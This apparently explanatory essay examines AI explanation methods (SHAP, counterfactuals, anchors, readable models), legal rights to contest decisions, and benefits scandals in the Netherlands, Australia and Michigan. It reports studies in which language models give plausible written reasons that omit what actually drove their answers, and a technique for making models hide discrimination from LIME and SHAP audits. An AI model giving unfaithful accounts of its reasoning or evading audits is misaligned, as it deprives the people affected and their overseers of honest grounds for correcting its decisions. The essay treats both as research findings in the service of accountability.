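*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) constructs a more extreme case, in which three inputs have SHAP values of 6, 6 and 10. The input with the value of 10 never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only when another input has already taken the score past the threshold. A lender could instead compute SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision. This would distinguish F, where each input would get −0.125, from G, where each would get −0.375. But the paper shows that even these SHAP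 values can stay the same when the way a system decides changes substantially.

An attribution shows how an applicant's score came to differ from the average, while a counterfactual shows what would have changed the decision. Both lenders could list the same reasons in an American refusal notice, namely no steady job and missed payments. A counterfactual would give this applicant much better advice. A regulator who wants to know how heavily a lender relies on missed payments across thousands of applicants could learn more from attributions.

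A decision often has more than one counterfactual. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* counts a set of inputs as an explanation only if changing all of them alters the decision and changing just some of them does not. By this definition, F has one explanation, made up of both inputs, and G has two, each with a single input. An applicant at G who hears only about missed payments, which may stay on file for years, won't learn that a job would be enough. The paper's method lets the lender rate how hard each change is, so that the search finds easier ones first, but lenders rarely know what is easy for a particular person. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering several different counterfactuals.

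### Anchors: facts that settle the result

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) address a weakness of LIME, their earlier method, whose explanations don't show which other cases they apply to. If "not" makes the model rate a film review more positively, LIME gives the word a positive weight, and a reader may wrongly expect it to have the same effect in the next review. An anchor is an if-then rule that states which cases it covers. For example, if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost certainly rate it as positive.

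A rule's coverage is the share of altered cases that satisfy it. Its precision is the share of those cases that get the same result as the original case, and the minimum in the paper is 95 per cent. The software starts with an empty rule and tries adding each of the applicant's characteristics as a condition. It tests the resulting rules on altered cases, keeps the most precise and repeats this until the rule is precise enough. If several rules qualify, it chooses the one with the widest coverage.

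At lender F, "no steady job" is an anchor for refusal. Everyone without a steady job scores 20 or 30 and is refused, so the anchor's precision is 100 per cent, and it covers half of all applicants. "Missed payments" is an equally good anchor. At G, half of the people without a steady job get the loan, so that rule has a precision of only 50 per cent. The anchor at G needs both conditions and covers a quarter of applicants. Anchors therefore distinguish the two lenders, as counterfactuals do. But an anchor describes what was enough to cause the refusal, and the applicant has to work out what would undo it.

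Ribeiro and colleagues also computed anchors for a model trained on loans from the website Lending Club. A credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For some applicants with scores between 649 and 699, the rule for a good loan also included a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Another model predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, and one of its anchors for rearrest included being male and black. A defence lawyer could easily object to such a short rule.

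### Rudin's alternative: a model people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to serve as their own explanations, instead of black boxes that need explaining. Any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, she says, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Günther and colleagues have since proved that common post-hoc explanations reveal nothing reliable about a model's other predictions if the model may be arbitrarily complex.

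One of her examples is a short set of rules that competes with COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The rules predict an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1 per cent of those entries wrong, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. The short rules are also easier to criticise, since anyone can see that one of them applies only to men.

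A machine-learning program called CORELS wrote these rules. It looks for the list that minimises:

> share of cases the rules get wrong + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Other programs produce points tables with small whole numbers, similar in form to the table that counted against the Finnish applicant.

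A long model can also have short explanations. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of accounts in arrears. The list could have hundreds of entries, but the lender can explain a refusal exactly by showing the applicant just one condition they met. That explanation may still be incomplete as advice. Lender F's model is in effect such a list, with the entries "no steady job" and "missed payments", and an applicant who met both but learned of only one would fix it and be refused again.

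### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many computer scientists believe that making a model easier to explain makes it less accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that accuracy and explainability generally move in opposite directions. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted a readable model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

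Her theoretical argument concerns what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. It goes roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently, and no model can tell them apart from the files.
2. With noisy outcomes, many models are about equally accurate, because extra complexity has little left to predict.
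3. Simple models can approximate many complex ones, so a large collection of good models probably includes some simple ones.
4. For noisy problems, there is therefore probably a model that is both simple and about as accurate as the best.

The argument makes such a model likely but doesn't guarantee one for any particular dataset. It also applies only to noisy problems, as Rudin acknowledges in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Recognising images and processing language are not noisy in this sense, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and complex neural networks dominate there. The argument covers credit scores and predictions of rearrest, but an employer who uses a language model to rank free-text job applications can't rely on it.

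Measurements on tabular data support Rudin in part. *XNNTab* (2025) compares black boxes with readable models on seven datasets, scoring them from 0 to 1. On five datasets, the better of two traditional readable methods came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it fell short by about 0.10 and 0.19. A neural network designed to be readable nearly eliminated the 0.19 gap but only reduced the 0.10 gap to about 0.06. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes two other studies. In one, covering 16 pharmaceutical tasks, readable models were somewhat less accurate. The other, on public policy uses, found no direct trade-off, but also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

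Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a simple model. Rudin objects to comparing the newest neural networks with decision trees built by a method from 1984. That method chooses one split at a time, so it may miss a much better tree of the same size. Newer programs search for the best small tree but need more computing power. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tests sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those designed to keep a model small take significantly longer to train.

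When a loan or benefit decision uses a table of facts, the few extra hours of computing needed to build a readable model are a minor burden. The model may also lose little accuracy, but nobody can know without building one and testing it. Rudin therefore suggests prohibiting black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the added complexity is justified.

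Companies have a commercial reason to resist both proposals, because they would struggle to charge a court for every use of three short rules.

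## Can these explanations show whether a decision was wrong?

People who ask why a lender refused them often suspect a mistake, and they hope that the explanation will settle the matter. But several different things can count as a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose a bank means to lend to everyone with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. It could wrongly refuse someone because:

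- the file contains false information, such as another person's debt
- the model misreads an accurate file, and estimates a 75 per cent chance of repayment when people with such files repay 85 per cent of the time
- the estimate is right, say 70 per cent, but this applicant is one of the 70 in every 100 who would have repaid

The bank accepts mistakes of the last kind when it sets its threshold, because nobody can tell from the file who the 70 are. A refusal can also be unlawful even if all the bank's figures are correct, as with the Finnish points for gender. Post-hoc explanations are much better at exposing false data and unlawful criteria than at showing that a model has drawn the wrong conclusion from a file.

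### What an explanation reveals about other cases

Suppose a lender refuses a woman who earns €2,000 a month and tells her that €3,000 would have been enough. She will probably assume that €3,200 would be enough too. Günther and colleagues asked when an explanation supports conclusions like this. Their test works as follows:

1. List all the models that the lender could be using, given what the applicant knows.
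2. Keep those that give her the result she got. Call this set P.
3. Keep those models in P that would also give her the explanation she got. Call this smaller set E.
4. Choose some other people at random, and list every combination of results that the models in P could give them. Do the same for E.

The explanation is informative if there is some chance that E allows fewer combinations than P. An explanation can rule out some models and still fail this test, because the remaining models may allow all the same combinations of decisions about other people. An accurate letter that only repeated the decision would also fail.

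The example can be worked through if income is the model's only input. Take two other people, who earn €2,500 and €3,500. The table shows how many combinations of results are possible for them:

| What the applicant knows about the model | Before the explanation | If €3,000 would have been enough | If €3,000 is the closest income that would have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| It approves everyone above a certain income | 3 | 2 | 1 |
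| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A model with a single threshold can't approve someone who earns €2,500 and refuse someone who earns €3,500, which leaves three combinations. If the applicant learns that €3,000 is enough, she can also rule out that both people are refused. But if she knows nothing about the model, she can't rule out that it approves someone who earns exactly €3,000 and refuses someone who earns a euro more. All four combinations remain possible, so she learns nothing about these two people from the explanation. The last column adds a guarantee that the lender would refuse everyone whose income is less than €1,000 away from hers.

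Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for models with many inputs:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how steeply the score changes with each input at the applicant's exact position (LIME computes a variant) | Any smooth function | The slope can only change gradually |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
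| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer change would have worked |

The proofs rely on the fact that a sufficiently complex model can behave one way very close to the applicant and any other way elsewhere. Somebody could alter the model in a tiny region around her file to produce almost any gradient without changing the result for anyone in the random group. A similar method works on SHAP, even though SHAP averages over many other files. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average and on files that match hers exactly in at least one respect, and a deep enough tree can treat those files separately from everyone in the group. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the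 same argument applies to any finite number of them.

All of this can happen even when the lender is honest and the software has no programming errors. Günther and colleagues assume that the software computes every explanation exactly, so clearer letters and faster computers wouldn't solve the problem.

The result is strict because it covers only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. An anchor with a precision of 95 per cent tells her that most people who satisfy the rule get the same outcome as she did. She would reasonably find that useful, but it counts as uninformative because any particular group of people could be among the exceptions. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions about probability to future research. They also study only tabular data, such as the facts on a loan application, and not text or language models.

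Real models are finite, and a lender could, for example, tell applicants that its decision trees never have more than six levels. Explanations of individual decisions would then reveal something about other cases. The theorem is therefore a good argument for explaining the system as well as individual decisions. The exceptions for anchors and counterfactuals help less than they seem to, because the usual counterfactual software searches for a close alternative without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

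### An error somewhere nearby

An applicant can also compare an explanation with common sense. This is natural with counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote describe these as the standard approach in machine learning to helping people understand decisions made about them. Suppose the lender refuses someone who earns €2,990 and says that €3,000 would have been enough. The applicant may object that an otherwise identical applicant who earns €3,000 should get the same answer. If that is right, the model has misjudged one of them, but perhaps the lender should have refused both.

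Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises when people combine other explanations with other reasonable expectations. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises the applicant's score, although most people would expect the opposite. If the expectation is correct and LIME's formula fits well enough, the model's estimates must be wrong for some inputs close to this applicant's. They may still be right for this applicant, or wrong by too little to change any decision.

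An applicant given an anchor might learn that a short time in the current job was enough for a refusal, and reply that ten years without a missed payment should be enough for approval. Suppose the anchor is 95 per cent precise, and more than 5 per cent of the altered files that the software tests satisfy both rules. If the applicant's rule is correct, the model must be misjudging some of those files, but this does not show that the applicant's own file is one of them.

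Common sense can also be wrong. A lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, who can legally sign a contract. Higher incomes usually make repayment more likely, but a very high income may come from irregular self-employment.

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind aren't enough to overturn a decision, because most models are wrong somewhere. They accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for a challenge. Even a starting point is useful, because people who ask for human intervention under Article 22(3) of the GDPR don't have to prove that the model was wrong. A suspicious explanation can help the reviewer decide where to look.

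The paper also says that companies should not treat such explanations as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR, but the CJEU suggested in CK's case that a counterfactual might be enough. The two positions are compatible to some extent, because the Court was describing what a company must tell a customer, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what the customer needs to win a challenge. However, the Court justified the right to an explanation by saying that people need it to contest decisions. If a counterfactual can't support a successful challenge to the model's judgment, that reasoning suggests companies should have to explain more.

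### Conflicting and manipulated explanations

An applicant who gets a second explanation of the same decision may find that it doesn't match the first. Günther and colleagues review studies by Krishna and colleagues (2024) and Bordt and colleagues (2022), which found that different methods tend to give widely different explanations and that the results are sensitive to the chosen settings. With the two hypothetical lenders, for example, the size of the neighbourhood used in LIME determined how much a steady job seemed to matter. Hwang and colleagues (2026) examined how SHAP alone can produce several explanations.

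Two explanations can disagree without either being false, since a SHAP value and a counterfactual describe different things. But if one method ranks income as the most important factor and another ranks address first, the applicant can't tell which to challenge. According to *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), using several methods can help reveal errors, but there is no established way to resolve conflicts between them. The lender therefore has some freedom to choose the explanation it prefers.

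A dishonest lender can even build a model that hides discrimination from LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model on altered files, many of which don't resemble any real person. The lender's model could detect these artificial files and apply a harmless rule to them, while penalising an ethnic minority among real applicants. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on LIME and SHAP in 2020, and showed in 2021 that counterfactuals can be manipulated too.

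Later work has made the problem look harder to solve. Sharma and colleagues (2024) describe how developers can search for a model that comes with innocent-looking explanations. This could be hard to distinguish from ordinary development, because many models often predict about equally well and developers have to choose one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) found that checking explanations afterwards is hard. These studies show what a company could do, but they don't measure how often companies do it.

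The lender's motives therefore matter. A developer who uses SHAP to find faults in a model wants to know the truth, and an occasional misleading result may do little harm. A lender in a dispute with an applicant wants the decision to stand, and it controls the model, the explanation method and the settings. Bordt and colleagues studied such adversarial situations and found that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts.

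One response is to give a court or regulator access to the model itself. Fresz and colleagues cite Busuioc, Curtin and Almada's argument that only disclosure of the model allows proper scrutiny, because somebody has selected the details in an explanation. An inspector with access could run real applications through the model and change one detail at a time, without relying on the lender's explanation software. This would be a sensible use of the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets, though the Court doesn't require authorities to run such tests.

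### How the methods compare with what the law requires

Fresz and colleagues examined several areas of European and German law, including company directors' duties, data protection, product safety and liability, and concluded that each needs explanations with different properties. An applicant wants the reasons for one refusal, for example, while someone checking a product's safety may need to understand the whole model. Existing methods did not fully meet the requirements in any of these areas. They fell short especially on correctness, meaning whether an explanation matches the model, and on stating how confident anyone can be in the explanation. In 2026, three of the same researchers published a systematic review of what they call the "law-XAI translation gap" (XAI stands for explainable AI).

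Legal experts who looked at actual explanations were also dissatisfied. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed them several kinds of explanation for a fictional bank's credit decisions, including SHAP values and examples of similar people who got a different result. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals. Participants found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and they didn't agree that any one method complied with the GDPR. Their views depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

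The study is small, and the researchers deliberately chose people who work on law and AI, so it can't show how common these opinions are among lawyers. But ordinary applicants would probably not find the explanations any easier to understand. The paper appeared in January 2025, a month before the CJEU used similar reasoning about people's rights in CK's case.

Developers who need to choose a method can consult a ranking by Sovrano and colleagues. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability and brevity, and weighted the ratings by what each provision of the AI Act appears to require. These are the scores for Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, for four methods. A perfect score is 1:

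| Method | Matches the model | Stable and hard to manipulate | Brief | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, a method for finding several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The figures look more precise than they are. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the initial ratings, then changed all of them after reading the literature on each method. Nobody measured how the methods performed on real decisions, and Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores don't prove legal compliance. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but it also depends on the ratings, which they didn't vary in that check.

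SHAP got a perfect score for matching the model, but it can still be uninformative. Its values may accurately summarize how the applicant's score differs from the average without showing how the model treats anyone else. For example, the refused applicant's values were the same at both hypothetical lenders, although the lenders treated other people differently. The ranking doesn't capture this limitation, so it is more useful as a warning against LIME than as the sole basis for choosing a method.

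### Reasons written by language models

If a language model ranked the job applicants, an employer might ask it for its reasons. Its explanation can be far easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but the model generates it as text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the ranking. LIME and SHAP at least run altered files through the model and record how its output changes.

The best-known evidence comes from two 2023 studies, which Veldanda (2026) summarises in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*. Turpin and colleagues gave models questions designed to reveal social stereotypes and asked them to reason step by step. In their written reasoning, the models often defended a stereotyped answer without mentioning the detail that had influenced it. Lanham and colleagues tested how much models rely on their written reasoning when they answer. Reliance varied by task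 and was often lower in larger models. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact results may not apply to current ones, but the studies show that a plausible explanation can leave out the real cause of an answer.

Veldanda's own experiment concerns differences between groups of people. It tested five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a detail, such as a name, that suggested the person's gender, race, age or religion. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it.

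The two explanations in each pair differed by 30 words on average, and by fewer than 14 in half of the pairs. Their reading level differed by about two American school grades on average. They also differed in tone, in how cautiously they stated their conclusions and in how many reasons they gave. All these differences were statistically significant.

The differences between the explanations are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. The main test is whether the size of the difference is greater than zero, regardless of who got the longer or kinder explanation. Two texts about people with different names will almost always differ a little, even if both names suggest white men. The experiment would be more convincing if it showed that explanations differed more between groups than within them. The difference in length was 5.9 times as large for Qwen3 32B as for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but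 this could be just because Qwen3's explanations vary more in length, whoever they are about.

Veldanda also tried telling the two models with the largest differences to ignore personal characteristics, or to write equally detailed and respectful explanations for everyone. Neither instruction significantly affected style, but they did reduce by 78 to 95 per cent the difference in how much a person's explanation changed when the decision changed. Veldanda treats that measure as a rough indicator because it doesn't distinguish a faithful explanation from a generic one.

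Veldanda asked each model to justify the opposite decision on the same facts. The models answered all but a few requests, which failed for technical reasons. They hadn't made the decisions they were explaining. Being able to justify either decision is a more serious problem for accountability than differences in length. If a model can write reasons for refusing an applicant and then for approving the same applicant, a persuasive letter is very weak evidence that the decision was right.

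Older explanation methods can also serve some groups worse than others. Veldanda describes an audit in which Balagopalan and colleagues tested LIME-type explanations on four datasets from finance, healthcare, admissions and criminal justice. The explanations matched the model substantially more closely for some protected groups than for others, so some people would have received less reliable reasons.

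If a benefits agency applies fixed rules and uses a language model only to put the result into plain English, staff can check the letter against the rules. When the language model itself ranks job applicants, there are no such rules to check its explanation against. But the employer can change the name on an application, run it again several times and see whether the ranking changes. The employer would learn more about discrimination this way than by asking the model whether the name mattered.

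### What a limited explanation can still expose

Some critics conclude that the law should stop relying on explanations. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a paper on the AI Act's right to explanation, calls explanation rights a reassuring but misleading response to the mismatch between legal and machine reasoning. In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2024) consider explanation tools insufficient and even risky as a protection for human rights, and urge regulators to reconsider the right to explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues instead for AI that people can justify.

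Defenders can reply that an applicant often needs to know only which piece of information counted most against her. Suppose a woman's credit file has forty entries, and she learns from the explanation that a 2023 court judgment did the most damage. She has never been to court, and the judgment concerns someone with the same name. She can prove this from public records without knowing how the model treats anybody else, so the proof that SHAP can be uninformative doesn't undermine her complaint.

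Freiesleben and colleagues cite this kind of mistaken identity as an example of false data. A file might also list the same debt twice or show an old employment status. People often can't see such errors because they know only the data they entered themselves. If the corrected file would pass the bank's test, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model.

Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to have "what-if" access, which would let them run a limited number of altered files through the bank's model to see whether they would pass. The limit would make it harder for anyone to reconstruct the model. Applicants could then check some of what the bank had told them, if the same model answered their queries and made the decisions.

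An explanation is less useful to people who can't see the records behind it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is told she has an "insufficient credit history". She can't check whether that assessment is accurate or whether the lender treated similar people the same way. The paper presents this as one type of failure and gives no estimate of how common it is. The woman in the court judgment example would also have been worse off if the explanation had left out the judgment and listed only other entries. She needs the full list of her data as well as the reasons, and the GDPR already lets her ask for a copy.

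Explanations can expose unlawful criteria for a similar reason. "You would have got the loan as a woman" describes only how the model treats one applicant's file when the sex is changed, but a discrimination tribunal needs that comparison. A man who received this explanation wouldn't have to show that he would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections like this one, so their conclusion about explanations doesn't apply to such objections. However, a lender is unlikely to volunteer such an explanation, and its absence doesn't prove that the decision was lawful.

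If the file is accurate and the criteria are lawful, the applicant has to argue that the model's prediction was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest looking at other models the bank could equally well have chosen. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. So a model picked at random from the group has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant.

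This shows that the decision depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a strong reason for a person to review the case, although it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. The argument assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the bank had no good reason to prefer the model it used. The bank could reply that it has to set a threshold somewhere and that some applicants will always be close to it. That is a reasonable defence of having a threshold, but a weak reason for refusing to consider anything else about an applicant on whom equally good models disagree.

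An applicant can also offer evidence that the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a student accused of cheating who shows her professor earlier drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history, which the professor can take into account. They want people to have the same opportunity when software makes the decision. If software had flagged the student, its conclusion might have been fair given only the submitted text but still wrong given the drafts. An explanation of the software's reasoning would not have included this evidence, because the software did not have it. At most, the explanation could have suggested which evidence to bring.

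Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already supports these demands. Their argument is fairly strong for extra evidence, because Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view. It is more ambitious for what-if access and the results of alternative models, neither of which the CJEU required in CK's case. They acknowledge that training several models costs money, that what-if access may reveal trade secrets and that answering every applicant's evidence takes time. But they question whether a company should automate decisions at all if it can't give people what they need to contest them. A lender that already compares several models before choosing one might not have to spend much more to keep the others and report how many would have approved the applicant.

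## Has disclosure led to accountability in practice?

A woman who learns that her credit file contains a stranger's court judgment still needs the bank to remove it. Whether an organisation corrects such a mistake, and whether anyone can force it to, depends on more than the explanation, so the evidence has to come from systems used on real people. In the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan, benefits agencies made false accusations or demands on a huge scale while withholding important facts. Amsterdam and New York City tried openness. If secrecy kept the first three systems going, disclosure should have stopped them sooner, and the systems in Amsterdam and New York should have been easier to control.

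### Dutch parents who had to repay everything

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and can reclaim it if a parent did not qualify. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Between 2004 and 2019 it stopped parents' benefits and demanded back everything they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. The authority gave the victims no reasons, according to NL Times (2020), and treated dual nationality as suspicious.

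Software played a smaller part in this than people often assume. From 2013 the authority used a model that scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials did not learn why the model had picked a file. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But the demand to repay everything came from the officials' reading of the law.

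That reading was public, since the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, upheld it in published judgments until October 2019. But outsiders didn't know how the authority chose whom to investigate, or that some of its staff thought it was acting wrongly. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly and recommended compensation. One of the authority's lawyers had given similar advice that March, but parliament did not learn of her memo until 2020. By then a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws had spent years uncovering the facts.

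In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a role in the childcare benefits affair (Dutch News, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The cabinet resigned a month later. The affair was fully public by the election that March, but the prime minister's party again won the most seats and he returned to office. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

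A second inquiry into how this could have happened concluded that the courts had offered no protection and that the pursuit of supposed fraudsters had gone largely unnoticed for years, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

Poor records are still causing problems. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that some 20,000 parents may have received compensation they were not entitled to. NL Times (2026) reports that the ministry did not deny this. The ministry had assumed that its archive of letters to parents was incomplete, so it decided to believe parents who said they had never received a letter. It would have to reassess every file to know how many payments were mistaken.

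### Robodebt was simple enough for anyone to check

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It divided a welfare recipient's annual income from tax office records by 26, as Information Age explains, and compared the result with the income the recipient had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned nothing for six months while claiming benefits, then earned A$26,000 in a six-month job. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income.

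According to an Australian Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, the government claimed an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

By early 2017 campaigners and newspapers had explained the method, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman described it in a public report that April. The scheme continued for another two and a half years. Its complexity can't have been the obstacle to accountability, and for most of the time the scheme ran, neither was secrecy about how it worked.

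The government was much less open about the law. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews welfare decisions, told the government the same in individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous such decisions. The government didn't appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level, but an appeal could have produced a published ruling. People who contested their debts could therefore win while the government kept using the same method against everyone else.

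The practice ended because of a test case that the government could not confine to one person. Deanna Amato, a recipient represented by a public legal aid body, brought the case, and the government conceded it in November 2019. A class action followed, and in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement with A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. The judge saw little evidence at that stage that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

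The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023 that averaging of this kind was "in fact inconsistent with social security legislation", as quoted in LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales law society. New evidence from internal memos and sworn testimony led the Federal Court to set aside the first settlement on 23 June 2026 and approve another, without anyone needing to see the program code. The court's judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), refers to a "fiasco in public administration". The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the new sum at A$548.5 million, including costs.

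### Michigan sent accusations to people who never saw them

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to make fraud findings automatically. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, spreading each person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. As a result, people who had worked for only part of a quarter appeared to have hidden some wages. The system then sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum.

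The Michigan League for Public Policy points out that the notices gave no reason for the finding. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its decisions, at first with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that initial review involved no fraud, an error rate of 93 per cent. The full review covered 62,784 cases and led to refunds of $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The agency reversed 85 per cent of the findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of those in which staff had taken part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but staff involvement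 clearly did not guarantee a sound decision.

Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped the automatic findings that August. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announces a settlement in which it agreed to make its reforms binding.

Damages took much longer. The state repaid what it had seized but fought any further compensation (Michigan Public, 2022). The claimants first had to establish that they had sued in time, which took until April 2019 (State of Michigan, 2022). In July 2022 the state's supreme court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek money from the state for violations of their right to due process. The case ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024). The system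 had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, by Michigan Public's count.

### Would a right to explanation have stopped them?

All three agencies could have explained their decisions in a sentence or two. The amounts in these examples are invented:

| | What an accurate letter might have said | What the recipient could have done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | You paid €200 too little towards your childcare, so you must repay the whole €9,000 | Supplied a missing receipt. Until October 2019, the courts would probably have upheld the rule itself |
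| Australia | We divided your annual income by 26 and assumed you earned that amount every fortnight | Sent in old payslips and had this debt cancelled |
| Michigan | Your employer paid you $3,900 last quarter, so we assumed $300 for each of the 13 weeks, including those in which you claimed benefits | Shown which weeks they worked, if the letter had reached them |

An explanation would have helped most in Michigan, where the mistake was factual and easy to recognise. People there often failed to respond because they didn't know what they were accused of, or that they had been accused at all. A duty to give reasons would therefore have had to include making sure people received them.

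In Australia, many people who received debt letters worked out the reason for the debt but still had to disprove it with payslips from years earlier. Some no longer had the payslips, and others paid because a government department said they owed money. Even if the letters had explained the debts perfectly, the department could have continued until someone with power over the whole scheme stopped it.

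A right to explanation would have helped the Dutch parents least. A rule like Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not have covered the model's role, because the model only selected files for officials to check. Knowing why they had to repay would have helped parents whom the authority had confused with someone else or whose papers it had lost. The other parents faced a harsh rule that the highest court accepted, and they needed the court or parliament to change its mind.

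Other kinds of disclosure might have worked faster. If the Australian tribunal had published its decisions, the second claimant's lawyer could have cited the first claimant's victory. If Michigan had checked a few hundred random cases in early 2014 and published the error rate, people could have seen that MiDAS had to stop without understanding how it worked. The Dutch parliament would presumably have acted sooner if it had read the 2017 memo.

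These cases include only failures that somebody eventually exposed, so they probably understate how well secrecy can protect a bad system.

### Amsterdam published its model, tested it and gave it up

Amsterdam's Smart Check was software to help decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. The city listed it in the public Dutch Algorithm Register before it had affected many people. According to the entry, the model used 15 data points, an employee would check its output, and the city would run a pilot from April to July 2023 and then decide whether the method was better for residents. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) adds that a citizens' council on work and income gave advice on the design.

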